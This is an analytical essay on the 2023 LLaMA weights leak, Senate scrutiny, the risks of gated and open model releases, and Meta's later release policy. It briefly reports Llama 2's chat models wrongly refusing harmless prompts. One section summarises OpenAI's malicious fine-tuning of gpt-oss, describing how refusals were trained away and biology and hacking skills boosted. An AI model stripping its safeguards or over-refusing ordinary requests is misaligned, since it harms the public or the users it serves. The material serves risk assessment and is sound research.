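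Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was closer to Manning on the open models already available. He called their risks "relatively limited" and saw room for small and medium-sized open models. But he worried that much more capable open models would follow within two or three years, and that their developers would be unable to monitor use or withdraw access. Amodei also had a commercial interest, opposed to that of Prakash and Falcon, because Anthropic sold access to its own closed models.

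### What the senators proposed later

By the time of the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms from many lawsuits over what users post. At the hearing, Blumenthal called for independent testing and for licences for companies doing high-risk AI development. In September 2023 the two senators published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models.

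Two years later, the senators proposed testing models before any move to licensing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced models for risks such as loss of human control and use as weapons by foreign adversaries. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licences, but the bill does not require models to pass the tests.

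This bill would not have covered LLaMA. Its definition of deployment, providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, would include sending weights to approved researchers, as Meta did. But the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For the largest LLaMA, that gives 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

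The bill had still not come to a vote by September 2026, when AI agents broke into public websites and other computer systems. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Blumenthal and Hawley used these incidents to press congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Senators from both parties were also working on another AI safety bill. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

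Hawley meanwhile took up liability, the remedy Russell had recommended in 2023. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law. At Hawley's hearing the day before, Blumenthal was still asking senators to support the testing bill.

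## Assessing the risk of a leak before release

The senators based their charge that Meta did no "meaningful risk assessment" on the LLaMA paper and the model card. Writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, they said that in those documents Meta "appears not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release". That claim is too strong, because Meta tested the model for several kinds of harm and published a short section on ethics. But Meta did not discuss in either document what would happen if the weights reached people it had not approved.

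### What Meta tested

Touvron and colleagues ran four standard tests for toxicity, bias and false statements.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models complete about 100,000 sentence openings, and an automatic rating service scored each continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The 7B model averaged 0.106 and the 65B model 0.128. When the researchers repeated the test with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, the 7B model's score fell to 0.081 but the 65B model's rose to 0.141.

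One of the two bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. A model without a preference would assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability half the time. LLaMA-65B did so 66.6% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3 (67.2%) and Meta's earlier model OPT (69.5%). Its rate was highest for sexual orientation (81%) and lowest for race (57%).

The other bias test measured how often the model correctly identified whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people's occupations. The 65B model was right 77.5% of the time overall, but only 63.3% of the time when the pronoun was "he", "him" or "his" and the occupation was held mostly by women.

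The last test used questions that invite people to repeat popular misconceptions. LLaMA-65B answered 57% of them truthfully, compared with 28% for GPT-3, but it was still wrong on more than four in ten.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that these tests were "not sufficient" for understanding the models' risks. All four mainly concern harm LLaMA might do by accident, such as insulting a user or repeating a myth. A scammer chooses the prompts, discards the bad answers and may fine-tune the model. A low toxicity score doesn't show that the model would be hard to misuse in this way, because an effective scam message is polite.

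### Ethics in the model card

Meta AI wrote in the model card that LLaMA was intended for AI researchers studying language models, including ways to reduce bias and false statements. This guidance could inform an approved researcher's work, but it could not control how someone who downloaded the torrent used the model.

The card does have a section headed "Ethical considerations", which the senators' wording does not reflect. Meta AI warned there that LLaMA would probably reproduce biased and offensive material from the web, and that nobody should use it for decisions about "matters central to human life". It named misinformation among the risky uses, the closest the section comes to discussing deliberate misuse. The only mitigation it listed was a filter that selected web pages for training by their resemblance to Wikipedia and its references. This improves the quality of the training text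 but does little to stop a model from writing a fraudulent letter.

The LLaMA model card does not include fraud, spam or malware among its risks. It also includes no estimate of how likely a leak was, who would use the weights afterwards, or how much more they could do with LLaMA than with the models they already had.

Meta may have considered these questions privately, and the senators allowed for this by writing "appears". The public record supports their charge about the risk of a leak, contradicts it about ethics in general, and doesn't show what Meta did internally.

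### The comparison with GPT-4

The senators contrasted Meta's documents with OpenAI's more extensive ones. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 18 days after Meta announced LLaMA. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve areas of risk. Meta also tested for some of these, such as false statements and bias, but the LLaMA documents have no counterpart to others, including influence operations, weapons, cybersecurity, privacy and economic effects.

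OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts help examine GPT-4, many of them by trying to make it misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

OpenAI also spent much longer on this work than Meta did. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI evaluated and adjusted it for about seven months before the launch. According to the model card, Meta trained LLaMA between December 2022 and February 2023, the month it announced the models. That left little time for outside experts to look for ways the models could be misused, even if Meta had wanted them to.

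Some of the difference is reasonable. OpenAI was selling a stronger model to the public, while Meta was offering a weaker one to researchers and asking them to study its faults. OpenAI's document also did not exist yet when Meta released LLaMA, so Meta could not have followed its example.

A card like OpenAI's would not have answered the senators' question about a leak, either. OpenAI relied partly on monitoring users and enforcing its policies, which works only while the developer controls access to the weights. It also left custom fine-tuning out of the card's scope, although that is one of the first things people do with a downloaded model.

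The most useful part of the card for judging a leak is its comparison of the launched version of GPT-4 with an early version that had few safeguards. OpenAI found that the early version gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities. People with the weights can remove safeguards, so the early version is a better guide to what they would end up with.

### Estimating the chance of a leak

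Assessing a gated release requires estimating how likely the weights are to leak and how much harm a leak would cause.

If each of n recipients independently leaks the weights with probability p, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives this probability for several values. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p and there is no public count of the researchers Meta approved.

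| Chance that each recipient leaks | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 5,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even if each recipient has only a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, a programme with 1,000 recipients is more likely than not to have a leak. To keep the chance of a leak below 10%, each recipient's chance would have to be under about one in 9,500, which a developer can't establish from an application form.

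The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about p, the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights. One leak is about what you would expect from 1,000 recipients if p is 0.1%, or from 100 recipients if p is 1%.

The assumption of independence leaves out causes that affect many recipients at once. Suppose Meta thought its vetting was equally likely to be good, with each recipient having a 0.02% chance of leaking, or poor, with each having a 0.18% chance. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients is about 51% instead of 63%. It is lower because most of the expected leaks occur when vetting is poor, and in that case several people may leak the same files, which does no more damage than one leak.

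Other factors raise the estimate. An approved researcher may put the weights on a server that a whole department can use, which makes the real n larger than the number of approved applicants. Thieves may break into a recipient's computer. Some people may apply in order to post the files, and approving even one of them makes a leak almost certain, however careful everyone else is.

These corrections matter most when the estimate is neither very low nor very high. With 5,000 recipients, a developer could reasonably plan on the weights staying private only if p were far below 0.1%.

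### Estimating what a leak would add

The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. To estimate it, the developer picks specific kinds of misuse and compares how well people could carry them out with and without the model. The developer should test the strongest version of the model that an attacker could realistically make, such as a fine-tuned chatbot in LLaMA's case, or a version with the refusals removed if the model was trained to refuse harmful requests.

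Meta already had some of the numbers for such a comparison. Touvron and colleagues listed other models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gets 25%. GPT-NeoX-20B, which anyone could download, scored 33.6%, and LLaMA-65B scored 63.4%. Compared with GPT-NeoX-20B, the leak would greatly improve what the public could run. But the paper also lists a score of 55.1% for Flan-T5-XXL, which Google had openly released in 2022, and this makes the gain look much smaller.

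The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline and on whether the test resembles the misuse. Flan-T5 was good at short answers to exam questions, but a fraudster needs a model that can hold a conversation. Meta could have fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot, had people run a few mock scams with it and with the older models, and compared the results. This would not have cost much by Meta's standards, as the Stanford team built Alpaca for less than $600.

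Such a test might well have supported releasing LLaMA. No large wave of abuse appears to have followed the leak, and a careful assessment in February 2023 could have predicted that. Meta could also have shown the assessment to the senators.

### Judging a gated release as if it were public

If a leak does the same harm as a public release, the expected harm from a gated release is roughly the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm of publishing the weights. (This ignores misuse by the approved recipients themselves.) If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, a release to 1,000 people has 63% of the expected harm of a public one, and a release to 5,000 has 99%. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish should not send it to thousands of researchers. For 20 laboratories with the same 0.1% chance each, the figure is only 2%, so gating can work for a small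 group.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) sensibly argues against treating release as a choice between open and closed. But a large gated programme is a much less stable compromise than it looks, because leaked weights are no easier to recall than published ones.

Defenders of gating can reply that it still delays wider access. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that LLaMA's weights leaked after about a week of gated access. The open model Falcon came out about three months after Meta announced LLaMA. If the added risk lasted until Falcon's release, gating removed about one week of it out of thirteen.

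A longer delay could be worth more, particularly if people use it to prepare. Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, proposes a plan like this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company would consider both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and would release models in stages while supporting defenders. Meta published no comparable plan for LLaMA, and defenders could not have done much in a week anyway.

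Gating also deters some companies and casual users, but how much this helps depends on the kind of harm. If the main worry is thousands of people using a model for petty abuse, turning away half of them is a real benefit. The plausible harms from LLaMA were mostly of this kind, so deterrence had some value. It is a much weaker reason to gate a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the few determined people who might do something catastrophic are the least likely to be put off.

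### OpenAI's test of a model fine-tuned for misuse

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they were testing whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

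In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagine an attacker who has technical skill and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but lacks the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals by training it further and rewarding it whenever it complied with an unsafe request. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. This is strong evidence that refusals should count for little in assessing the risk of releasing open weights, at least against an attacker as skilled as the researchers.

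For biology, the researchers then trained gpt-oss to answer specialist questions while searching the web. They had found it was weakest at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they took procedures from the internet, used another model to insert errors and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

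The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' baseline. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High", on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. It was generally the best open model, but usually by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about three to five points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

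The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web access rarely helped. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the more realistic exercises, which involved working through a simulated network.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High". Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small and wrote that the findings contributed to the decision to release.

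The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models in the same way. Other weaknesses in the study could have made the altered model look safer than it was. The training sets were fairly small, the software that let the model use tools was simple, and OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might add that material back.

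Wallace and colleagues also recommended considering absolute risk, because small marginal risks can add up. If every developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, a series of releases can lead to a very dangerous model without anyone making a decision that looks reckless.

OpenAI was judging its own product, though it brought in outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4 at the Alignment Research Center. METR (2025) reviewed the method for the two areas OpenAI tested, but did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

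### Meta's rules since 2025

Meta published its first framework for catastrophic risks in February 2025. In version 1.1, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a model that reached the "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model at the next level down, "high".

Meta replaced these rules in April 2026 with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. A model now counts as high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes Meta describes. The old standard was that the model would "uniquely enable" one, so more models should now qualify. But the consequence has been softened from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which lets Meta release a high-risk model once it has confirmed that safeguards bring the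 risk down to "moderate or lower".

The new rule could still amount to a ban on releasing high-risk models as open weights. Meta says it will assume that attackers can retrain an open-weight model, and that it will try retraining the model itself to find the upper limit of its abilities. OpenAI's test showed that such retraining removes ordinary refusals. If Meta applies its rule strictly, it will have to either find safeguards that survive retraining or withhold the weights.

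Under Meta's framework, a model's cybersecurity risk stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each. If it does better, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and won't deploy it in that form until Meta has run harder tests. In biology, one example standard requires a high-risk model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when users try to trick it. That standard makes more sense for a model on Meta's own servers than for one whose weights other people have, because they can train the refusals away.

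The framework also counts automated fraud, one of the harms people feared from LLaMA, as a catastrophe when it happens on a scale that causes large financial losses. This includes long confidence scams that begin with a friendly conversation. A single fraudulent plea for money, like the one in the senators' letter, would be far too small to count.

It is less clear how Meta would treat another release like LLaMA's. The framework distinguishes an "open release" of weights from a "limited deployment" to vetted and trustworthy outsiders. When Meta judges whether the safeguards are strong enough for a model it does not plan to release openly, it takes the model's "narrower availability" into account. This is reasonable if outsiders use the model on Meta's servers. If they receive the files, Meta is again assuming that limited access will stay limited, which proved false in 2023. The definitions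 don't make clear which category a gated download belongs to. Meta could fix this by counting any transfer of weights to a large group as an open release.

Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to deploy a model. Outside experts may advise them, but no one outside the company has to approve. Meta promises to publish a report on the risks of each major release. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a model Meta first offered without the weights, covers the framework's three areas of risk and the process that led to the launch.

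On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. According to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model had extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and it met the thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". A late report is a minor fault for a closed model, because the developer can still withdraw the model if outsiders find a mistake. But anyone who wanted the weights of Muse Spark Open could already have downloaded them by the time outsiders could read the full report.

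## From the leak to the release of Llama 2

Meta was probably already working on LLaMA's successor when the weights leaked. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, reported that training the largest new model took about 1.7 million processor-hours. That would take about five weeks on 2,048 processors, the number Meta had used for the largest LLaMA. Turning the models into chatbots took several months of research, though some of this may have overlapped with the training. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, only four and a half months after the 4chan post. The leak therefore doesn't explain why Meta built another model, but it could have affected whom Meta gave it to.

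### The options for the next model

Meta's easiest option was to keep the same application process. That would have kept it on good terms with academics, but it would have had to expect another leak, since LLaMA had leaked in only about a week. A research-only licence would also have continued to exclude companies that were willing to follow the rules.

If Meta had sent the weights to only a few dozen laboratories, through links that expired quickly, a leak would have been less likely. This would also have excluded most of the volunteers who built software around LLaMA, because few could claim a research affiliation. From May they could have switched to Falcon, which anyone could download.

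API access would have met most of the senators' concerns, and the leak had not made this option less viable. But Meta would have had to pay for the computers and find customers, and it had no cloud business through which to sell access. OpenAI was already selling a much better model, GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU, against 68.9% for the largest Llama 2.

Publishing the weights meant permanently giving up control of them. This threatened Meta's business less than it would have threatened OpenAI's, because Meta earned its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models. An open release could also bring more users under a licence. People who downloaded LLaMA from a torrent had no contract with Meta, but if the official copy was free and convenient, most users would get it from Meta or a partner and accept a licence.

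The leak had also made publication look safer. Before March, one of the best downloadable models was Flan-T5-XXL, which scored 55.1% on MMLU, nearly 14 points below the largest Llama 2 model. By July, people could privately run the leaked LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.4%, 5.5 points below. In an assessment of marginal risk, Llama 2 would therefore have added less risk than if Meta had kept control of its previous model.

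### What Zuckerberg said in June

At LLaMA's launch in February, a Meta spokesperson said the company was not using the model in its products. Meta's statements in March defended its approval process. In June, the week of the senators' letter, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta was building generative AI into all of its products, VentureBeat reported. He also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA, or the model underlying it, would be "the engine that powers" AI agents for small businesses and creators on Meta's apps.

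Zuckerberg was more guarded about releasing the next version. According to The Decoder's account of the interview, he did not rule out making it open and said Meta was mainly discussing how to do so. He also said that people widely respected LLaMA's research licence. This is more plausible for companies with lawyers than for hobbyists, many of whom were presumably using leaked copies.

About a week after the letter, The Information reported that Meta was working on a version for commercial use. VentureBeat, citing that report, noted that the work was continuing despite the senators' questions. The report doesn't show when Meta made the decision, but a company of its size would be unlikely to plan a commercial release within a week, so the idea was probably older than the letter.

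### The two releases compared

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had asked in their letter how Meta was updating its policies now that anyone could get LLaMA. Meta partly answered them by releasing Llama 2, whether or not it intended to. The last column of the table marks the changes relevant to their questions.

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | Does it answer the senators? |
|---|---|---|---|
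| Who could get the weights | Researchers whom Meta approved case by case | Anyone who gave contact details and accepted the licence | No. They had asked how Meta vetted applicants |
| Commercial use | Prohibited | Allowed, with a separate licence for the very largest companies | They had not asked |
| Other conditions | No military, surveillance or biometric use | An acceptable use policy, and no using the model or its output to improve other language models | Partly, as a step against abuse |
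| Versions | Base models: 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | Base and chat models: 7B, 13B, 70B. Meta held back the 34B versions | Partly. They had asked when Meta would withhold a model |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | None | Chat models only | Yes, for the chat models |
| Safety testing | Four standard tests | Standard tests, about 2,000 hostile prompts and more than 350 human testers | Yes, for Llama 2 |
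| Documentation | Paper and short model card | Paper with a long safety section, model card, guide to responsible use and sample code | Largely. They had wanted something like GPT-4's system card |
| Data from Meta's users | None among the listed sources | None, as the paper states outright | Yes, for Llama 2 |

Meta dropped the vetting for Llama 2, but it still requires people to fill out a form with their contact information before they can download the model from Hugging Face.

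Under an unusual clause in the licence, any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Fortune (2023) found this hard to reconcile with the altruistic tone of the announcement. Very few companies were that large, and several of them competed with Meta. The ban on using Llama 2 to improve other language models also protected Meta from competitors. OpenAI had a similar rule.

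The last row of the table conflicts with a remark Zuckerberg made in June. According to The Decoder, he said Meta would train its next model on more data from the company's own services than it had used for LLaMA. He may have been thinking of versions for Meta's own products, or the plan may have changed.

#### Teaching the chat models to refuse

To make the chat models safer, Meta had people write prompts that were likely to provoke a harmful answer, compare several of the model's replies and pick the safest. Meta used their choices to train another model to score replies for safety, then adjusted the chat models so that their replies scored higher.

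Touvron and colleagues illustrated the effect with a prompt that asked for a scam email requesting $10,000. An early version of the chatbot wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. A later version refused and explained that scams are unethical. The example closely resembles the senators' test, in which LLaMA wrote a plea for money while posing as someone's son. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since a fake plea for money is an obvious example of fraud.

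The training made the chatbot refuse some harmless requests. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a much larger share of 210 harmless requests that Meta had designed to sound dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

The human testers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. With an early version of the 7B chatbot, each tester found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a forbidden answer. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate fell to 0.45 an hour. Some testers looked for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues called these testers' findings "marginal" and said Meta had dealt with them, but gave no details. The testing and retraining took several months, so much of it must have happened before the senators wrote, six weeks before the release.

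These results are a poor guide to what someone could do with the weights. The testers attacked the chatbot by writing prompts, while anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it. A user who wanted a model without refusals didn't have to retrain one, because Meta published the base models alongside the chat models. In one automated test, 24.6% of the 70B base model's answers were toxic, compared with 0.01% for its chat version and 21.8% for LLaMA-65B. Touvron and colleagues advised developers to add substantial safety training before using the base models, but Meta had no way to make them do it. The safety work mainly helped people who wanted a safe chatbot, such as a business building a customer service tool, and did much less to stop the fraudsters the senators were worried about.

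#### The model Meta held back

Meta trained a 34B version of Llama 2 but delayed its release because it had not had enough time to test it. The senators had asked whether Meta would withhold models above a certain size or level of capability. The delay did not follow that kind of rule, since Meta released the larger and generally stronger 70B model on the day Llama 2 launched. It does show that Meta was willing to hold back one size of a model because the safety work was unfinished, which it had not visibly done with LLaMA. Five weeks after the launch, Meta released a 34B model for writing code, built on Llama 2.

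### Whether the leak influenced the decision

Some people at Meta had wanted an open release even before the leak. GZERO Media traced the idea to LeCun, who reportedly proposed it in early 2023, when Meta felt left out of the excitement over ChatGPT. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy teams opposed it, reminding Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on the company's platforms. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told him that an open approach could attract regulators who were already pursuing Meta, according to two people familiar with her concerns. At a meeting in late January, Zuckerberg told executives that he had made his decision, and that Meta would reorganise some of its teams and change its priorities. A month later, Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, so if he had decided in favour of openness, that did not yet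 include publishing the weights.

Both articles appeared months after the events, and the Times relied on anonymous sources for Newstead's warning. But they fit what Meta said in February 2023. Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the launch that Meta was committed to an open model of research, and the LLaMA paper stressed that the training data was compatible with open-sourcing. This is good evidence that the leak did not give Meta the idea. But it does not explain why Meta kept the weights from the general public and banned commercial use in February, then did neither in July.

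The work of outside developers may have prompted that change. Luke Sernau, an engineer at Meta's rival Google, wrote in an internal memo that, because the leaked model was Meta's, the company had "effectively garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor". The journalist Harry McCracken similarly wrote in Fast Company in 2026 that Zuckerberg realised he could improve Meta's models faster by sharing them. Siegler (2026), in *Meta’s Complicated AI Context*, quoted both and argued that openness became Meta's strategy only retroactively, after the leak. All three wrote from outside Meta, so their accounts don't establish what anyone there thought, and McCracken published his three years after the events.

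Meta's statements from July 2023 are compatible with this account but don't mention the leak. Zuckerberg wrote that open source "enables many more developers to build with new technology" and, in a post quoted by Fortune, that a more open ecosystem would unlock more progress. Touvron and colleagues wrote that, "based on our experience", openness draws on the wisdom and ingenuity of people across the field. That experience may have included LLaMA, but Meta had also spent years giving away PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models. Siegler thinks PyTorch's success guided the decision too. The university teams behind Alpaca and Vicuna had probably obtained LLaMA legitimately, so Meta would have seen some benefits of outside work even if nobody had leaked the files.

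There is less evidence that the leak convinced Meta that restricting access was pointless. In March the company said it still believed in its release strategy, and in June Zuckerberg said that people respected the licence. The Llama 2 paper, whose authors include Touvron, Lavril and several others who had worked on the first LLaMA, lists LLaMA among "public releases" alongside BLOOM and Falcon, as if access had never been restricted. But Meta had already used similar wording in its February announcement, before the leak, so this may only be loose language.

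The futility of gating would also explain only part of what Meta did. Anyone could download the leaked files, but companies still had no permission to build products on them. Meta could have published the weights for research and kept the commercial ban, which Zuckerberg believed was working. It could also have moved to an API, an option the leak left open. Permission for commercial use was the biggest change in the licence, and a desire to have businesses build on Llama explains it much better than the futility of gating does.

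The senators' letter probably made little difference to the decision to release Llama 2. Newstead had warned about this kind of attention months earlier, and when it came, Meta went ahead anyway. The letter may have influenced how Meta presented the release, since the company had six weeks to expand its documentation. Blumenthal noticed the improvement but did not attribute it to the letter.

Meta was most likely already inclined to release its models openly, for commercial as well as scientific reasons, and the leak made it easier to do so. The leak gave the company four months of evidence that many developers would use an open model and that no obvious wave of abuse would follow. Falcon added to the pressure from May, because a gated Llama 2 would have had to compete with a model that anyone could use. This explanation fits the order of events, but so would one in which the leak played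 no part. Without the leak, Meta might still have released Llama 2 openly, perhaps a little later or with a stricter licence.

### LeCun's testimony in September

Two months after the release, on 19 September 2023, LeCun appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) argues at length for open models without mentioning LLaMA or its leak. He had an obvious reason to avoid the subject in front of senators, since the leak was an example of Meta losing control of a model.

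LeCun argued that outsiders can find weaknesses in an open model and help fix them, and that small businesses and researchers gain tools they could not build themselves. He thought a single open model could become a standard for the whole industry, as the internet had. But he added, "That doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced." He did not explain how to identify the exceptions. He also told the committee that he did not develop Meta's products or policies, so his remark did not commit the company to anything.

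In principle, this put LeCun closer to critics of open release such as Bengio than his reputation suggests. They differed more on who should decide. Bengio wanted the government to define which models were too dangerous to publish. LeCun praised the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from Meta and other companies, though he also wanted governments to agree on common standards for testing and transparency.

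LeCun also presented openness as a way for the United States to stay ahead. He said that by opening its current tools, the country could improve its models faster than others, including potential adversaries, could obtain and build on them. But an adversary can download an open model on the day it comes out, so the argument works only if American developers gain more from the release than foreign ones do, or if American companies keep their next model to themselves for a while. A year later, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool on one of Meta's early models.

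By then, openness had become central to Meta's image. Fortune (2024) described Llama as the core of "a complete strategic pivot" to generative AI and wrote that developers in Silicon Valley now saw Zuckerberg as a champion of "democratizing tech".

### Meta's release policy in 2026

Meta published new Llama models until April 2025, when Llama 4 got a poor reception. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. By then Meta also had a commercial reason to be careful because, as Siegler points out, competitors can train their own models on the output of another company's models, perhaps especially easily if the weights are open.

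On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

The first of these was Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no special terms for very large companies. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that the model would normally need about 55 GB of memory for its 30 billion parameters, but Meta reduced this to under 20 GB by storing each weight in four bits. It can therefore run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Gerganov had used the same technique to fit the smallest LLaMA on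 a laptop a week after the leak.

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the release, in which he complained that American restrictions were helping foreign laboratories (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), his main argument was that the biggest risk from AI is one entity having too much control. Hawley had said much the same at the July 2023 hearing. But he and Blumenthal went on to propose licences for developers, while Zuckerberg asked the government to remove obstacles to open models.

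Two releases in October showed which models Meta now makes open. *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, introduced Meta's most capable models, which the company offered through an API. Three days later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and is much larger than Glimmer. Meta said that open models spread the benefits of AI and help safety research across the field. Muse Spark Open's licence has "limited commercial terms", so it is stricter than Glimmer's, though many developers can use the model for free. Meta listed llama.cpp among the programs that can run it.

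Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, though he still expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted their development to stay centred in the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In 2023, Meta gave researchers the largest LLaMA and then published the largest Llama 2. Now it sells access to its strongest model and publishes weaker ones. This avoids the main weakness of the LLaMA release, because no outside researcher needs to hold the files of the model Meta most wants to protect.

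The policy fits less well with Zuckerberg's argument. If the danger is one entity having too much control, a company that keeps its best model to itself adds to that danger. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg had recently suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta's open models reduce this concentration of control only as far as they keep up with its closed ones. When Muse Wonder launched, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Wang's remark suggests that it won't, at least while Muse Wonder is Meta's best model.
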